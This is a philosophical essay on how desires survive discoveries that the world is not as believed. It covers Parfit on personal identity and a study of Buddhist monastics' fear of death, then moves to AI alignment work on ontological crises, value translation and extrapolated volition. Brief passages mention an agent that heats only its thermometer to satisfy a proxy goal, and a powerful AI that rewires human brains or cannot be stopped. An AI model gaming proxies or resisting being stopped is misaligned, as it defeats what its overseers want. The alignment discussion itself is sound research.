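If the chess player learned that his friend despised him, he could still ask himself whether he wanted to play on Thursdays, because the friend and the board would still be there. The man who spent thirty years trying to please a god and then stopped believing in it has a stranger problem, because he has nobody left to please. Philosophers use "ontology" for the kinds of things that someone takes the world to contain, and the former believer's ontology no longer includes the object of his desire.

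### Three kinds of discovery

Suppose a woman wants to save a copse near her village for its own sake, and then learns that the trees carry a disease that will spread to the orchards. She has discovered an unexpected property of the copse, and the test works as usual. We ask whether she would still want to save the copse with the disease vividly in mind.

Or she might learn that a copse is just trees growing close together. This is a reduction, a discovery that one thing consists in something more basic. The British philosopher Derek Parfit uses this example in *The Unimportance of Identity*, and says that someone who already knows about the trees learns only a fact about language on hearing that they count as a copse. Her desire would probably survive this discovery. But if her neighbour wants to save the copse because he thinks it has a spirit separate from the trees, he may feel that there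 is nothing left to save once he learns that there are only trees.

In an elimination, someone learns that the object of their desire does not exist. Perhaps the woman knew the copse only from an old map, and what she took for trees is a stain on the paper. We can ask whether she would want to save the copse if there were one, and whether she now wants to save some other wood. She might say yes to one question and no to the other, and the general form of the test doesn't indicate which answer counts. Sobel's argument that informed desires are more genuinely for their object doesn't help, because there is no object.

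People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether they have reduced something or eliminated it. Parfit gives witches as a clear case of elimination, since there were only persecuted women. But he thinks we should admit that there are nations, even though a nation's existence just consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory. Someone else might insist that a nation would have to be something over and above its people and land, find nothing of the kind, and conclude that there are no nations. A patriot who accepts Parfit's view can ask whether he still wants to serve his country now that he knows what it consists in. If he accepts the other view, he has no country to serve. More information about the people and the borders won't help him choose between the two views.

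### Whether it is the same desire

We can say that a desire survived a discovery only if we can recognize it afterwards as the same desire. This is easy with the bride, because both before and after she learns the facts, the question is whether she wants to marry the same man. When someone discovers that the object of their desire doesn't exist or is something else, they may afterwards want something that only resembles what they wanted before.

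Brandt could try to avoid the question, since his definition also covers desires that cognitive psychotherapy would produce. Whatever the person wanted at the end would then be rational, whether the desire was old or new. That is enough for someone who only wants to know what to do next. But the former believer may also wonder whether the desire he had for thirty years was irrational, which depends on whether he would still have it. We also can't say that every new description of a thing replaces the old desire for it with a new one, because then the chemists who first analysed water would have shown that it was irrational to want a glass of it.

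By one standard, that of content, a desire stays the same if it is still for the same thing. In 1700 a woman who wanted water wanted what we call H₂O, though she had never heard of hydrogen. If we identify what people want by the thing itself, her desire survives the chemistry. But so does the neighbour's desire to save the copse, since the thing he wanted to save was in fact a group of trees, and no reduction could ever change what anyone wants. If we instead go by how people think of the thing, even learning some chemistry could end a desire for water. It is more sensible to ask which of their beliefs about the thing made them want it. The woman's desire then survives, because she didn't want water for being a simple element, but the neighbour's doesn't, because he wanted to save the copse for its spirit. This test is hard to apply, since people often can't say why they wanted something.

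Another standard is causal history, which counts the later desire as the same if it grew out of the earlier one. This seems too loose, because in Hubin's example a fondness for turning on taps grew out of a desire for cool drinks, but nobody would call them one desire. We could also look at a desire's role in the person's life, including what it leads them to do and what they give up for it.

These standards can give three different answers about the former believer. Suppose that five years after losing his faith, he still catches himself late at night wanting God to be pleased with him, although he thinks there is no God and never acts on the desire. He also wants to help poor families, a desire that grew out of decades of giving alms because he thought God commanded it. And he wants to finish a marathon, because a colleague talked him into running. Training gets him up before dawn, determines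 what he eats, and gives him people he would be ashamed to let down, much as his religion once did.

If we identify his old desire by its content, it has survived as the late-night wish. If we identify it by its causal history, it has survived as his concern for poor families, and if by its role, as the marathon. The marathon is surely the least plausible, though it may explain why he no longer feels lost. Content seems to matter most for judging the old desire, because he learned something about God. But if he wants to know which of his values to keep, the late-night wish is the least useful answer. Researchers who propose ways to translate an artificial agent's goals into a new model of the world have to make a similar choice.

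### Desires that lapse

A discovery can end a desire without showing that there was anything wrong with it. Suppose a sailor's ship goes missing, and for six years his wife wants, for its own sake, to be faithful to him. Then a survivor tells her that her husband drowned in the first week, and she no longer wants to turn down other men. Her desire was conditional on the belief that he was alive, and it lapsed when she lost that belief. But the news gave her no reason to think that being faithful to a living husband was not worth wanting.

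Brandt's definition doesn't allow for this. Once the survivor's story is publicly available, the wife's desire counts as irrational because knowing the story would extinguish it, and Brandt lists false belief among the sources of mistaken desires. He could add that the desire was subjectively rational until the survivor arrived. That excuses the wife for not knowing, but she may feel that she needs no excuse for having wanted to be faithful. Suppose instead that the survivor had told her that her husband was alive and had started another family in Valparaíso. She might also have stopped wanting to be faithful, but because of what she had learned about him. The output rule treats the two cases alike because the facts remove the desire in both.

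We can often tell whether a person's desire has only lapsed or whether they have turned against it by asking what they would want if the lost belief were true. The widow would want to be faithful if her husband were alive. The former believer might say that he would fast again if there turned out to be a god, which suggests that his desire has only lapsed. Or he might say that even then he would not want to please anyone who kept track of what he ate, in which case he has turned against what he used to want. To answer the question, the idealized self would have to suppose something it knows to be false, but it can probably do that, just as the idealized woman in the archive case could suppose that she had never read the register.

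This method doesn't sharply separate mistaken desires from conditional desires that lapse. The bride would also want to marry her sweetheart if he were the man she imagined, so perhaps her desire merely lapses too. Many desires that look like mistakes may be conditional on something the person never thought to mention. Calling a desire conditional also makes it easy to protect from criticism. Whatever a man learned about fame, he could say he had wanted it only on condition that it was better than it turned out to be.

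### Parfit on wanting to survive

Nearly everyone wants to go on living. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that most people are wrong about what this involves. *A Response* (1987) summarizes his view that most of us have strong but false beliefs about our own continued existence, perhaps without being aware of them, and that giving up these beliefs might change some of our emotions and moral principles.

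The false belief is that a person's survival is a deep further fact, beyond any continuity of body and mind, and must be all or nothing. This might be true if people had souls, but Parfit thinks the evidence is against souls. He holds a view he calls reductionism, that there is nothing more to a person than a brain, a body and a connected series of thoughts, experiences and other events.

He supports it by imagining an operation in which surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a new body. Two people wake up with his character and memories. He can't be both, because they are two different people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, because they are exactly alike. The best description is that he is neither. But he stands in the same psychological relation to each of them as he would to himself after an ordinary night's sleep, and it would be odd if having two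 such successors were as bad as having none. He concludes that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R consists of direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, and overlapping chains of them.

Dividing a person also creates a problem for identifying desires by their content. Parfit imagines wanting to be both a novelist and a philosopher, and suggests that after division, one of the resulting people could pursue each career. An objector says that this fulfils neither ambition, because the original person wanted to be a novelist himself. Parfit replies that there is no real question about whether the novelist is the original person, so nothing important can depend on whether we call the novelist by his name. The desire has the same role as before, since it still gets somebody to write the book. Whether it has the same content depends on the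 word "I", which no longer refers to anyone in particular.

How someone who accepts all this should feel about the future is less clear, and Parfit describes two positions. On the Extreme Claim, only the further fact could have given people a reason to be specially concerned about their own futures, so they have no such reason. We could then say that the concern was conditional on the further fact and ought to lapse. On the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives them a reason, so we could say that the concern can continue with a new object.

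Parfit finds both positions defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. He rejects the argument that, since people have special concern for their children without being identical to them, they could also have it for an R-related future self. His reason is that a defender of the Extreme Claim can ask why parents should care now about what happens to their children later.

If we accept the Moderate Claim, we still have to decide which part of Relation R matters. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, considers someone who will develop Alzheimer's disease. The direct links of memory and intention will weaken, but the chain of links will remain unbroken. Parfit thinks the direct links matter, and people dread losing them. Steuwer replies that dreading a change is different from ceasing to care about the person who has undergone it. Parents want their children to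 be successful and happy, but they don't stop loving the ones who aren't. If we learned that we would be tortured after developing Alzheimer's, we would be just as horrified as if we were going to stay well. Steuwer seems right about the horror, though someone who accepted the Extreme Claim would say that the horror needs a justification.

Parfit also tried something like cognitive psychotherapy on himself. He reviewed his arguments and vividly imagined having operations after which it would be an empty question whether he had survived. Instead of "I shall be dead", he told himself that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones. He reports that he cared less about the rest of his own life and his death, and more about other people's lives. The vivid imagining had a stronger effect, but it weakened his natural concern only for a while. Given the research on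 extinction, we might have expected this concern to recover.

Velleman's objection about representation applies here too. Both descriptions of death are accurate, and the longer one may be consoling because it is so abstract. A father could describe his daughter's death the same way and feel better without having any reason to think it mattered less. Parfit would answer that his description reminds him what death involves and corrects a false picture. That may be true of him, but we can't tell from the comfort alone how much came from the correction and how much from the abstract wording. Parfit presents these changes only as psychological effects, and says that other people may react differently.

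### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston replies that ordinary concerns never depended on a further fact, a view he calls minimalism. Steuwer, who doesn't share this view, explains that on it our practices may suggest a metaphysical picture, but their justification doesn't depend on whether the picture is true. For example, a couple might explain their marriage vows by saying that heaven has joined their souls, and then stop believing in souls. They would probably still keep their vows, and few people would think they had lost their reason to.

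*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* sets out the debate in more detail. Johnston attributes the following argument to Parfit:

One argument's premises are that personal identity consists in certain other facts, such as facts about psychological continuity, and that if one fact consists in others, only those others can have rational or moral importance. Its conclusion is that personal identity itself has no such importance.

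Johnston rejects the second premise. If every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles, the premise implies that nothing matters, because no particle matters in itself. He thinks it is more reasonable to accept that something can matter in itself even if the things it consists in do not. For example, a painting can be valuable in itself although its paint and canvas are not.

Parfit answers by limiting the premise to cases like the copse, where the connection is purely conceptual. Suppose an oracle tells a man everything about his body and mind ten years from now. If he then asks whether he will still exist, the oracle can only redescribe what he already knows. But someone who knew everything about the particles in another person's body would still have a lot to learn about that person, so the limited premise doesn't imply that nothing matters.

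Johnston objects that reductionism about persons is not a conceptual truth, because nobody could establish it just by thinking about the word "person". Parfit allows that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against it. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* accepts Johnston's objection and defends a more radical view that comes closer to eliminating persons. It takes this view from Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist philosophy, on which persons and everything else made of parts are useful fictions and not ultimately real.

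Parfit may not need to go so far. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he says that people who knew the other facts could work out who survives if they understood the concept of a person and had no false beliefs about what persons are. So he could say that we need evidence to rule out souls, and that only a question about concepts remains after that.

Even if Johnston wins this exchange, he has shown only that personal identity could matter in itself. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), he writes that when our deepest practical concerns "stand the test of criticism", the boundaries they follow are as "deep" as anything ever gets. Parfit could reply that his own arguments are the criticism, and that concern for one's own future fails this test. Johnston would then have to explain why it passes, and pointing out that people still have this concern would not be enough.

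Johnston seems right about many particular desires. A woman who wants to see her granddaughter married needs to be alive at the time, but nothing in her desire seems to require a soul. A man who wants to live forever because he thinks something in him is indestructible is more like the neighbour with his haunted copse. People's concern for their own futures may contain both kinds of desire, in which case neither philosopher would be right about all of it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, also disputes the practical conclusions Parfit draws from reductionism.

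Johnston later raised a metaphysical worry about ordinary concerns, which Kowalczyk (2022) discusses in *Johnston versus Johnston*. It involves "personites", which would be like people but shorter-lived. Johnston argues that if personites existed, they would have the same moral status as people. For example, a personite that existed only for this year would suffer all the pain of a dental operation and never enjoy the healthy teeth. Johnston finds the consequences untenable and concludes that there are no personites. Kowalczyk thinks Johnston's arguments fail. But by worrying about personites, Johnston seems to accept that facts about what exists could disturb our ordinary concerns, which is hard to combine with minimalism.

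### Fear of death among Tibetan Buddhists

If concern for survival depends on believing in a lasting self, people who deny that there is one should be less afraid of losing it. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction with Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian or nonreligious Americans.

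The researchers first asked 520 people, including 60 of the monastics, how closely connected they would be to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). All the monastics answered 0 for their selves in five years. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that some core of the self stays the same throughout life. In a largely separate part of the research, nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, completed a questionnaire about their own death. Four items concerned self-annihilation, including one about being frightened of dying within a year because of "the loss and destruction of the self".

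In another task, 1,181 people imagined having a fatal disease and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months of life. They chose whether to keep it or let a stranger have it, who could gain anywhere from a month to more than five years. The last column of the table gives the percentage who kept the medicine no matter how much longer the stranger would have lived.

| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
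|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (not religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (not religious) |

The monastics denied the lasting self most firmly but also feared its destruction most, even though 95% of them said they coped with the thought of death by reflecting that no self stays the same over time. They were not more afraid of death in general, since their total scores on the questionnaire were about the same as those of most other groups. The researchers also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer the items about self-annihilation, and the scholars' answers averaged only 2.23.

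Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics sincerely believe the doctrine but have not absorbed it deeply enough to change their fear of death. When people remember a first kiss or imagine next summer, they feel that they themselves had or will have the experience, whatever they believe about selves. The researchers add that the doctrine may remove belief in a soul that passes from one life to the next without changing this feeling. Death would then seem to the monastics like the end of the only self they still feel they have. The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so the simpler explanation that they believed in it less doesn't fit the data.

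The results don't settle the dispute between Parfit and Johnston. Johnston could say that the monastics gave up the metaphysical belief and kept the concern, as he would expect. Parfit could say that they gave up the belief only at the level of reflection, which is how he describes himself. His arguments convinced him of reductionism, but he expected that "at some other level" he would always have doubts. To decide between them, researchers would have to find people who don't believe in a lasting self at any level, and it isn't obvious how a questionnaire could identify them.

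The study also doesn't directly test whether facts remove fears, because the researchers compared different groups of people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned the doctrine. People who already feared death may have been more likely to enter a monastery, and people whose training constantly directs their attention to the self may react more strongly to questions about its destruction. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate one, which they say only prolonged meditation can remove. Brandt might make a similar distinction between hearing a fact many times and representing it vividly. If experienced meditators were less afraid, that would give some support to his view that repetition must be vivid to work.

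### Why a persistent fear may still be unjustified

If no amount of reflection or meditation would remove the monastics' fear, Brandt's definition would count it as rational, as it did the alcoholic's unshakeable craving. But people can go on fearing something they know is harmless. Parfit was afraid when he looked down from a high window in a skyscraper, even though he knew he was in no danger. He expected to feel a similar fear if he had to use a machine that would destroy his body and build an exact copy of it on Mars, even though he thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival.

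Evolution gives us a reason not to trust the persistence of this concern. Animals that didn't care about their own futures would have been more likely to die before passing on their genes. Parfit points out that we would therefore have this concern whether or not it was justified, so the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is. He adds that the evolutionary explanation doesn't count against the concern either. Most people's love for their children isn't a mistake just because it probably has a similar explanation.

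Parfit's arguments weakened his concern for his future for a time, but likewise neither the weakening nor the later revival showed whether the concern was justified. He distinguishes throughout between the question of how becoming a reductionist would affect people's attitudes and the question of whether those attitudes would be justified. Under Brandt's definition, the answer to the first question determines the answer to the second.

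### If conscious experience is an illusion

Some philosophers, called illusionists, hold that phenomenal consciousness (the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to have toothache) does not exist and only seems to. François Kammerer (2019), in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness*, points out that many people think experiences are good or bad because of how they feel. Illusionists who accept this link may have to revise their views about what is good and bad, perhaps in uncomfortable ways. Those who reject it have to explain why it doesn't hold, which is not easy.

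Suppose a woman wants her dog not to be in pain, and wants this because of how pain feels. If illusionism is true, we could say that the dog's pain is a state of its brain and body that lacks the special quality she imagined (a reduction), or that pain in her sense doesn't exist (an elimination). If we say the second, her desire might lapse. Hardly anyone would accept that she should stop caring when the dog yelps. This may be a reason to think, as Johnston might, that she never cared only about the special quality, or it may be a reason to doubt illusionism.

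It is also hard to see how she could test her desire in this way. The former believer can picture a world without God, and Parfit could imagine his operations in detail. But she would have to represent vividly, perhaps while she had a toothache, that nothing has the felt quality her tooth seems to have.

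## Carrying an agent's values into a new model of the world

When people learn that the world isn't as they thought, they usually go on wanting something, even if they can't say whether it is what they wanted before. An artificial agent may be left without a usable goal. In many theoretical designs, the agent's goal is a utility function that scores every state in its model of the world, and the agent chooses actions it expects to lead to high scores. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old utility function may not score any of them.

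de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have specified in terms of the movement of atoms. The programmers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a more accurate picture of the room but no way to work out which states count as the right temperature.

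Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. The theoretical agent AIXI has a goal of this kind, to maximize the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward is only a proxy for that. For example, an agent whose goal was a thermometer reading might heat only the thermometer.

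### Matching states by what they do

De Blanc's method translates the utility function instead. Call the old model O₀, the new one O₁ and the utility function U. The method looks for a map φ that matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or with several old states and a probability for each. The new score of a state s is then an average of old scores:

> U′(s) = the sum, over old states t, of φ(t given s) × U(t)

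De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

To find φ, De Blanc also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from the old model to the new one and need not be an exact inverse. The agent can predict what an action will do directly in the new model, or it can translate its situation into the old model, predict the result there and translate that result back. De Blanc wants the two predictions to agree as closely as possible, and likewise for predictions that start in the old model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

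Let Tˣ be a model's table of probabilities for moving from one state to another after action x, and let A be its table of probabilities for sensor readings in each state. D measures how badly one table approximates another, using a standard quantity from information theory called Kullback–Leibler divergence, and equals zero if the tables agree. De Blanc's method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

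> Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two sensor terms here follow his description in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula don't match.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

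De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Over ten runs it found several maps that no small change would improve. The best one matches each new end square with the corresponding old one and splits the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The third column of the table gives the resulting scores. The last column gives the scores when the same map is applied to a different goal, getting as far right as possible, for which the four old squares score 1, 2, 3 and 4.

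| New square | Matching old square | Score if only the right end counts | Score if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But the translation loses some information. If the agent moves right from the middle square, it will certainly reach the fourth. Predicting the same move through the old model gives a 14% chance of the third square, 36% of the fourth and 50% of the fifth. No map could get every prediction right, because four states can't keep track of five positions.

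A different problem appears in the last column, where the far end of the longer corridor is still worth 4 because an average of old scores can't be higher than the best old score. Perhaps it should be worth 5, but that depends on why anyone wanted the agent to go right, and the structure of the two models contains no information about this. Similarly, an agent that had never encountered pineapple could score it only by matching it with foods it already knew, so pineapple could never score higher than all of them. Under a full-information test, pineapple could come out best, because learning about something can produce a new desire.

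De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The method would take too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

### Keeping values by default

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with people's values instead of an agent's utility function. In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

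He asks us to suppose that people value warmth for its own sake, as a feature of the world and not just a pleasant sensation. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People try to picture the particles, but however fast they imagine them moving, the picture doesn't feel warm. They might despair and conclude that heat doesn't exist, or they might conclude that heat has turned out to have parts and that the bathwater contains as much of it as ever.

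Yudkowsky recommends the second reaction. He thinks that "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a scientific finding but is advice not to value warmth unless it is one of the basic ingredients of physics. No scientific discovery supports this advice.

Yudkowsky's proposal is almost the reverse of cognitive psychotherapy. If someone who values warmth pictures bouncing particles every evening for six weeks and the desire for warmth fades, Brandt would have to count that desire as irrational. Yudkowsky would reply that human feelings attach automatically to the everyday picture of the world and not to pictures learned from physics, so we should expect people to be unmoved by the particles. He advises them to imagine warmth whenever they imagine the particles.

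Brandt might complain that this is just conditioning, a way to protect a desire from the facts. But if heat is moving particles, someone who imagines the particles as warm believes nothing false. Yudkowsky's advice seems right about heat, and it would also help the father who pictured his daughter as a cloud of atoms. It helps less when people disagree about whether a discovery is a reduction or an elimination, as they might about pain if illusionism is true.

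Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone doesn't favour his default. Someone who no longer values warmth has no inner conflict, and neither does someone who values the motion of particles. A person who is still confused could become either. Yudkowsky can only appeal to that person's sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing. This argument is modest, but there is no stronger one for giving up warmth.

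The default doesn't always give a clear answer. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, then learned that they were two, they would have to decide whether to value both. Yudkowsky would also abandon some theories about what is valuable. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that the fluid was the valuable thing about warmth. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense for this person, on learning that there is no caloric, to return to the original liking for warmth and start again than to look for the most similar thing in physics, which might be electricity. Likewise, he thinks people who believed that goodness is whatever God commands should return to the feelings behind that theory instead of looking for the most godlike thing available.

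He leaves open how far back people should go. Many people think that everyone has certain rights, and this belief may have spread partly because Christians thought that God had created all souls equal. If we discarded every principle with a factual mistake in its history, we might lose some of our best ones, but if we kept them all, we would also keep some that people adopted through bad reasoning or to cheer for their own group. Arbital lists several possible rules, from keeping explicit moral theories wherever this isn't an enormous stretch to keeping only the feelings people had before they had theories.

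### Whether people know how to translate their values

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, doubts that people know how to carry their values into a new model of the world. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input and the new model supplies something else.

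People who learn physics keep functioning, but Dai thinks this is because they never really replace their old model of the world. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and use physics when they need it for a limited purpose. For example, a doctor can use chemistry to choose a painkiller without having to decide which arrangements of particles are pain.

This arrangement works well at present. It might stop working if people could copy or merge minds, because in the everyday model each body has one mind. Someone with a million copies who wanted to look after himself would have to decide whether the copies counted as himself. Parfit's divided man faces a smaller version of this problem. Dai suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values into a model that covers such cases. If so, Yudkowsky's default is less reassuring than it seems,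 because people wouldn't know what to transfer their feelings to.

One reply is that people already have a way of evaluating the physical world, even though nobody can write it down. Physical events cause a person to form an everyday picture of what is happening, and the person then judges that picture. Together, these steps form a process that starts with particles and ends with a judgment. But this process would also reproduce people's mistakes, such as judging that a wax apple is good to eat. It doesn't help with the million copies either, since the person has no settled picture of them to judge.

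*Ontological crisis*, a short reference article on LessWrong, describes losing faith in God as a clear human case, after which people have to reconstruct their preferences. Dai doesn't consider it a severe one, because the unbeliever's world still contains people and matter and differs from the believer's only in having no gods. The two models do seem similar, but someone may have cared about the people and the matter mainly because of the gods, and then a small change to the model could upset most of that person's values.

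### Three approaches to ancestor worship

An example from discussions of AI alignment has this feature. Suppose a woman tells the truth, works hard, burns incense every morning, and refuses to speak to a family whose great-grandfather cheated hers. She believes that the ghosts of her ancestors watch over her family, and she justifies almost everything she values by saying that it makes them happy, but then she stops believing in ghosts.

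She might give up everything she had justified in this way. She might keep it all for other reasons, or go on doing what would have made her ancestors happy if they were still around. Or she might keep most of it and reconsider the parts where ancestor worship had led her astray. This last option sounds the most sensible, but she needs some way to identify those parts.

To apply de Blanc's method, we would look for whatever in her new model behaves most like the ghosts' happiness in the old one. She thought the ghosts were pleased when she burned incense and hurt when she lied, and she judged their mood partly by how peaceful she felt at the shrine. The approval of her living aunts follows a similar pattern, but her aunts don't hear every lie, as she believed the ghosts did. Her own peace of mind probably fits better. So she might continue all four practices, including the feud, to keep her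 conscience quiet.

That would be a strange result, because a pill that removed her guilt would then do as well as telling the truth. Like the agent that heats the thermometer, she would be pursuing what had been only a sign of the thing she cared about. The method gives this kind of answer because it has to match every new state with an old one, and the ghosts existed in every state of her old model. If even the best map predicted badly, that could be a warning that no good translation exists, but de Blanc doesn't say how badly it would have to predict.

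Yudkowsky's default doesn't apply directly, since the ghosts haven't turned out to be made of anything. His advice about God suggests she should go back to the feelings she had before she used ghosts to explain them. Perhaps she loved her grandmother, hated being deceived and enjoyed finishing a job. She would then keep the honesty and the hard work, and might burn the incense in her grandmother's memory. She would probably drop the feud if she kept it up only because she thought her great-grandfather was still upset.

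But she may have learned to be honest with strangers only because she thought the ghosts could hear her. If she goes all the way back to her original feelings, she may lose this honesty too. Or her reverence for her ancestors may itself be one of those original feelings, so that she has nothing earlier to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens with an inborn tendency to trust a Hive Queen who knows everything. If they learned that no queen knows everything, they might transfer their trust to a queen who merely knows a lot.

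The full-information test keeps only the desires she would still have while vividly aware that there are no ghosts. She could easily stop wanting to continue the feud once she pictured the other family's children, who had cheated nobody. Her desire to be honest might or might not survive. If she would stop caring about honesty, that desire fails the test, however good its effects, because the test has no default in favour of keeping any desire. Even then, the desire might only have lapsed, as the sailor's widow's did. Her desire to burn incense might survive merely because she has burned it on ten thousand mornings.

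She might also distrust her own reaction to losing her belief. If a psychologist could predict exactly what she would value a year later, she could reasonably answer that she was confused, that almost everything she knew about right and wrong had involved the ghosts, and that she wanted help thinking it through before anyone treated her reaction as her real values. Brandt's procedure would give her time and facts, but its rules would not allow a wise friend to tell her what was worth caring about.

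### What the test needs before it can start

The test gives the woman some guidance because she can understand the discovery in terms she already uses. She knows what a ghost was supposed to be, and she now believes there are none. We can ask whether she still wants to avoid lies, burn incense and ignore the neighbours, because all three are still in her model.

De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent can't take the test in this way. Its goal is a set of scores for arrangements of atoms, while the facts are about quantum states, so the facts can't strengthen or weaken the goal. To find out whether the agent would still pursue the right temperature after learning quantum physics, someone first has to specify which quantum states have that temperature, which is the translation we hoped the test would provide.

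Human desires are less rigid, and people have some reaction to almost any description, so the test gives a result for them even without a translation. But the result may depend on the description, as it did for the father and the cloud of atoms. To decide that his reaction to the atoms shouldn't count against his love for his daughter, we have to recognize that the atoms and the daughter are the same thing under two descriptions. Recognizing this is also a translation, though we make it so easily that we hardly notice.

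The test may be more useful after someone has proposed a translation. If we told the woman that peace of mind was the closest match for her ancestors' happiness, she would probably say she had never burned incense for that. People who valued both kinds of "heat" could learn what chilli peppers and fires do and then decide whether they still wanted to treat them alike. The test can also lead people to reject an old value or discover a new one, which de Blanc's averages can't do.

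For this purpose, though, the person has to understand both models well enough to compare them. The woman does, and so do people who learn what heat is. In the cases that worry Dai, it isn't clear that anyone does. A man can read an accurate description of a mind that has merged with two others and still have no idea what would be good for him in that state.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky has also built something like the full-information test into a proposal for artificial agents. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the moral theory behind it. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. For example, a friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, so you bring lemonade because you think they would want that if they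 knew what was in the fridge.

Arbital lists Railton's theory among those most similar to Yudkowsky's, but Yudkowsky wants to explain what is right, not just what is good for a particular person. The extra arguments also go beyond Brandt's facts and logic. They might give the woman who worshipped her ancestors the help she wanted. But some experiences change people's minds without giving them any reason to change, and Yudkowsky mentions a rotating spiral pattern that could in effect hack someone's brain. He therefore counts only arguments that meet conditions the person would endorse. This again raises the question of whether the altruist should endorse the conditions before or after reading the novel that turns readers into egoists.

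Yudkowsky has a better answer to another kind of interference. Suppose a pill would make you want to murder children and think it right. On his theory, murder would still be wrong after you took it, because what you mean by "right" depends on the extrapolation of your mind as it is now, before the pill. Brandt's definition would count the new desire as rational if it were unshakeable, even though it came from a pill.

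Extrapolated volition and the rescue principle also depend on each other. Yudkowsky presents extrapolated volition as a rescue of the idea of rightness. Six apples on a table don't have a tag marked "6", but there are still six of them, and people can miscount. Likewise, he thinks actions can be right without having a special non-natural property, because there is a fact about how the extrapolation would come out. But when he explains why nobody should rescue the theory of caloric, he appeals to what people would want if they knew all the facts.

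So applying the rescue principle requires something like the test to identify mistakes, and applying the test requires something like a rescue to express old desires in new terms. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument is circular in places, and says we could equally call it self-consistent. The circularity may be tolerable for someone reflecting on their own values, who can stop if the conclusions start to look wrong, but it is more worrying in instructions for a powerful machine that may not let anyone stop it.

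### Giving the goal to a machine

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm explain why anyone would want a machine to follow idealized preferences. They consider a very powerful AI whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. No possible world would satisfy everyone's desires, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and one person's may conflict with another's. They argue that the AI might do better by rewiring everyone's brain so that people wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. They recommend theories based on ideal preferences as a promising alternative.

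Idealization alone doesn't remove this danger. If the AI's goal were whatever people's informed selves wanted at the time, the AI could still change people first and idealize them afterwards. Yudkowsky's answer to the murder pill would also help here, because it ties the goal to people's minds as they were before the AI changed them.

In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky applies the theory to everyone at once. The AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would then act on the wishes that most of these idealized people predictably shared. For example, it would stop another machine from turning everyone into paperclips but would let people choose their own pizza toppings. If the idealized people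 agreed about almost nothing, Yudkowsky would take this as a sign that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. But he warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, since that one would probably still have flaws that nobody could see.

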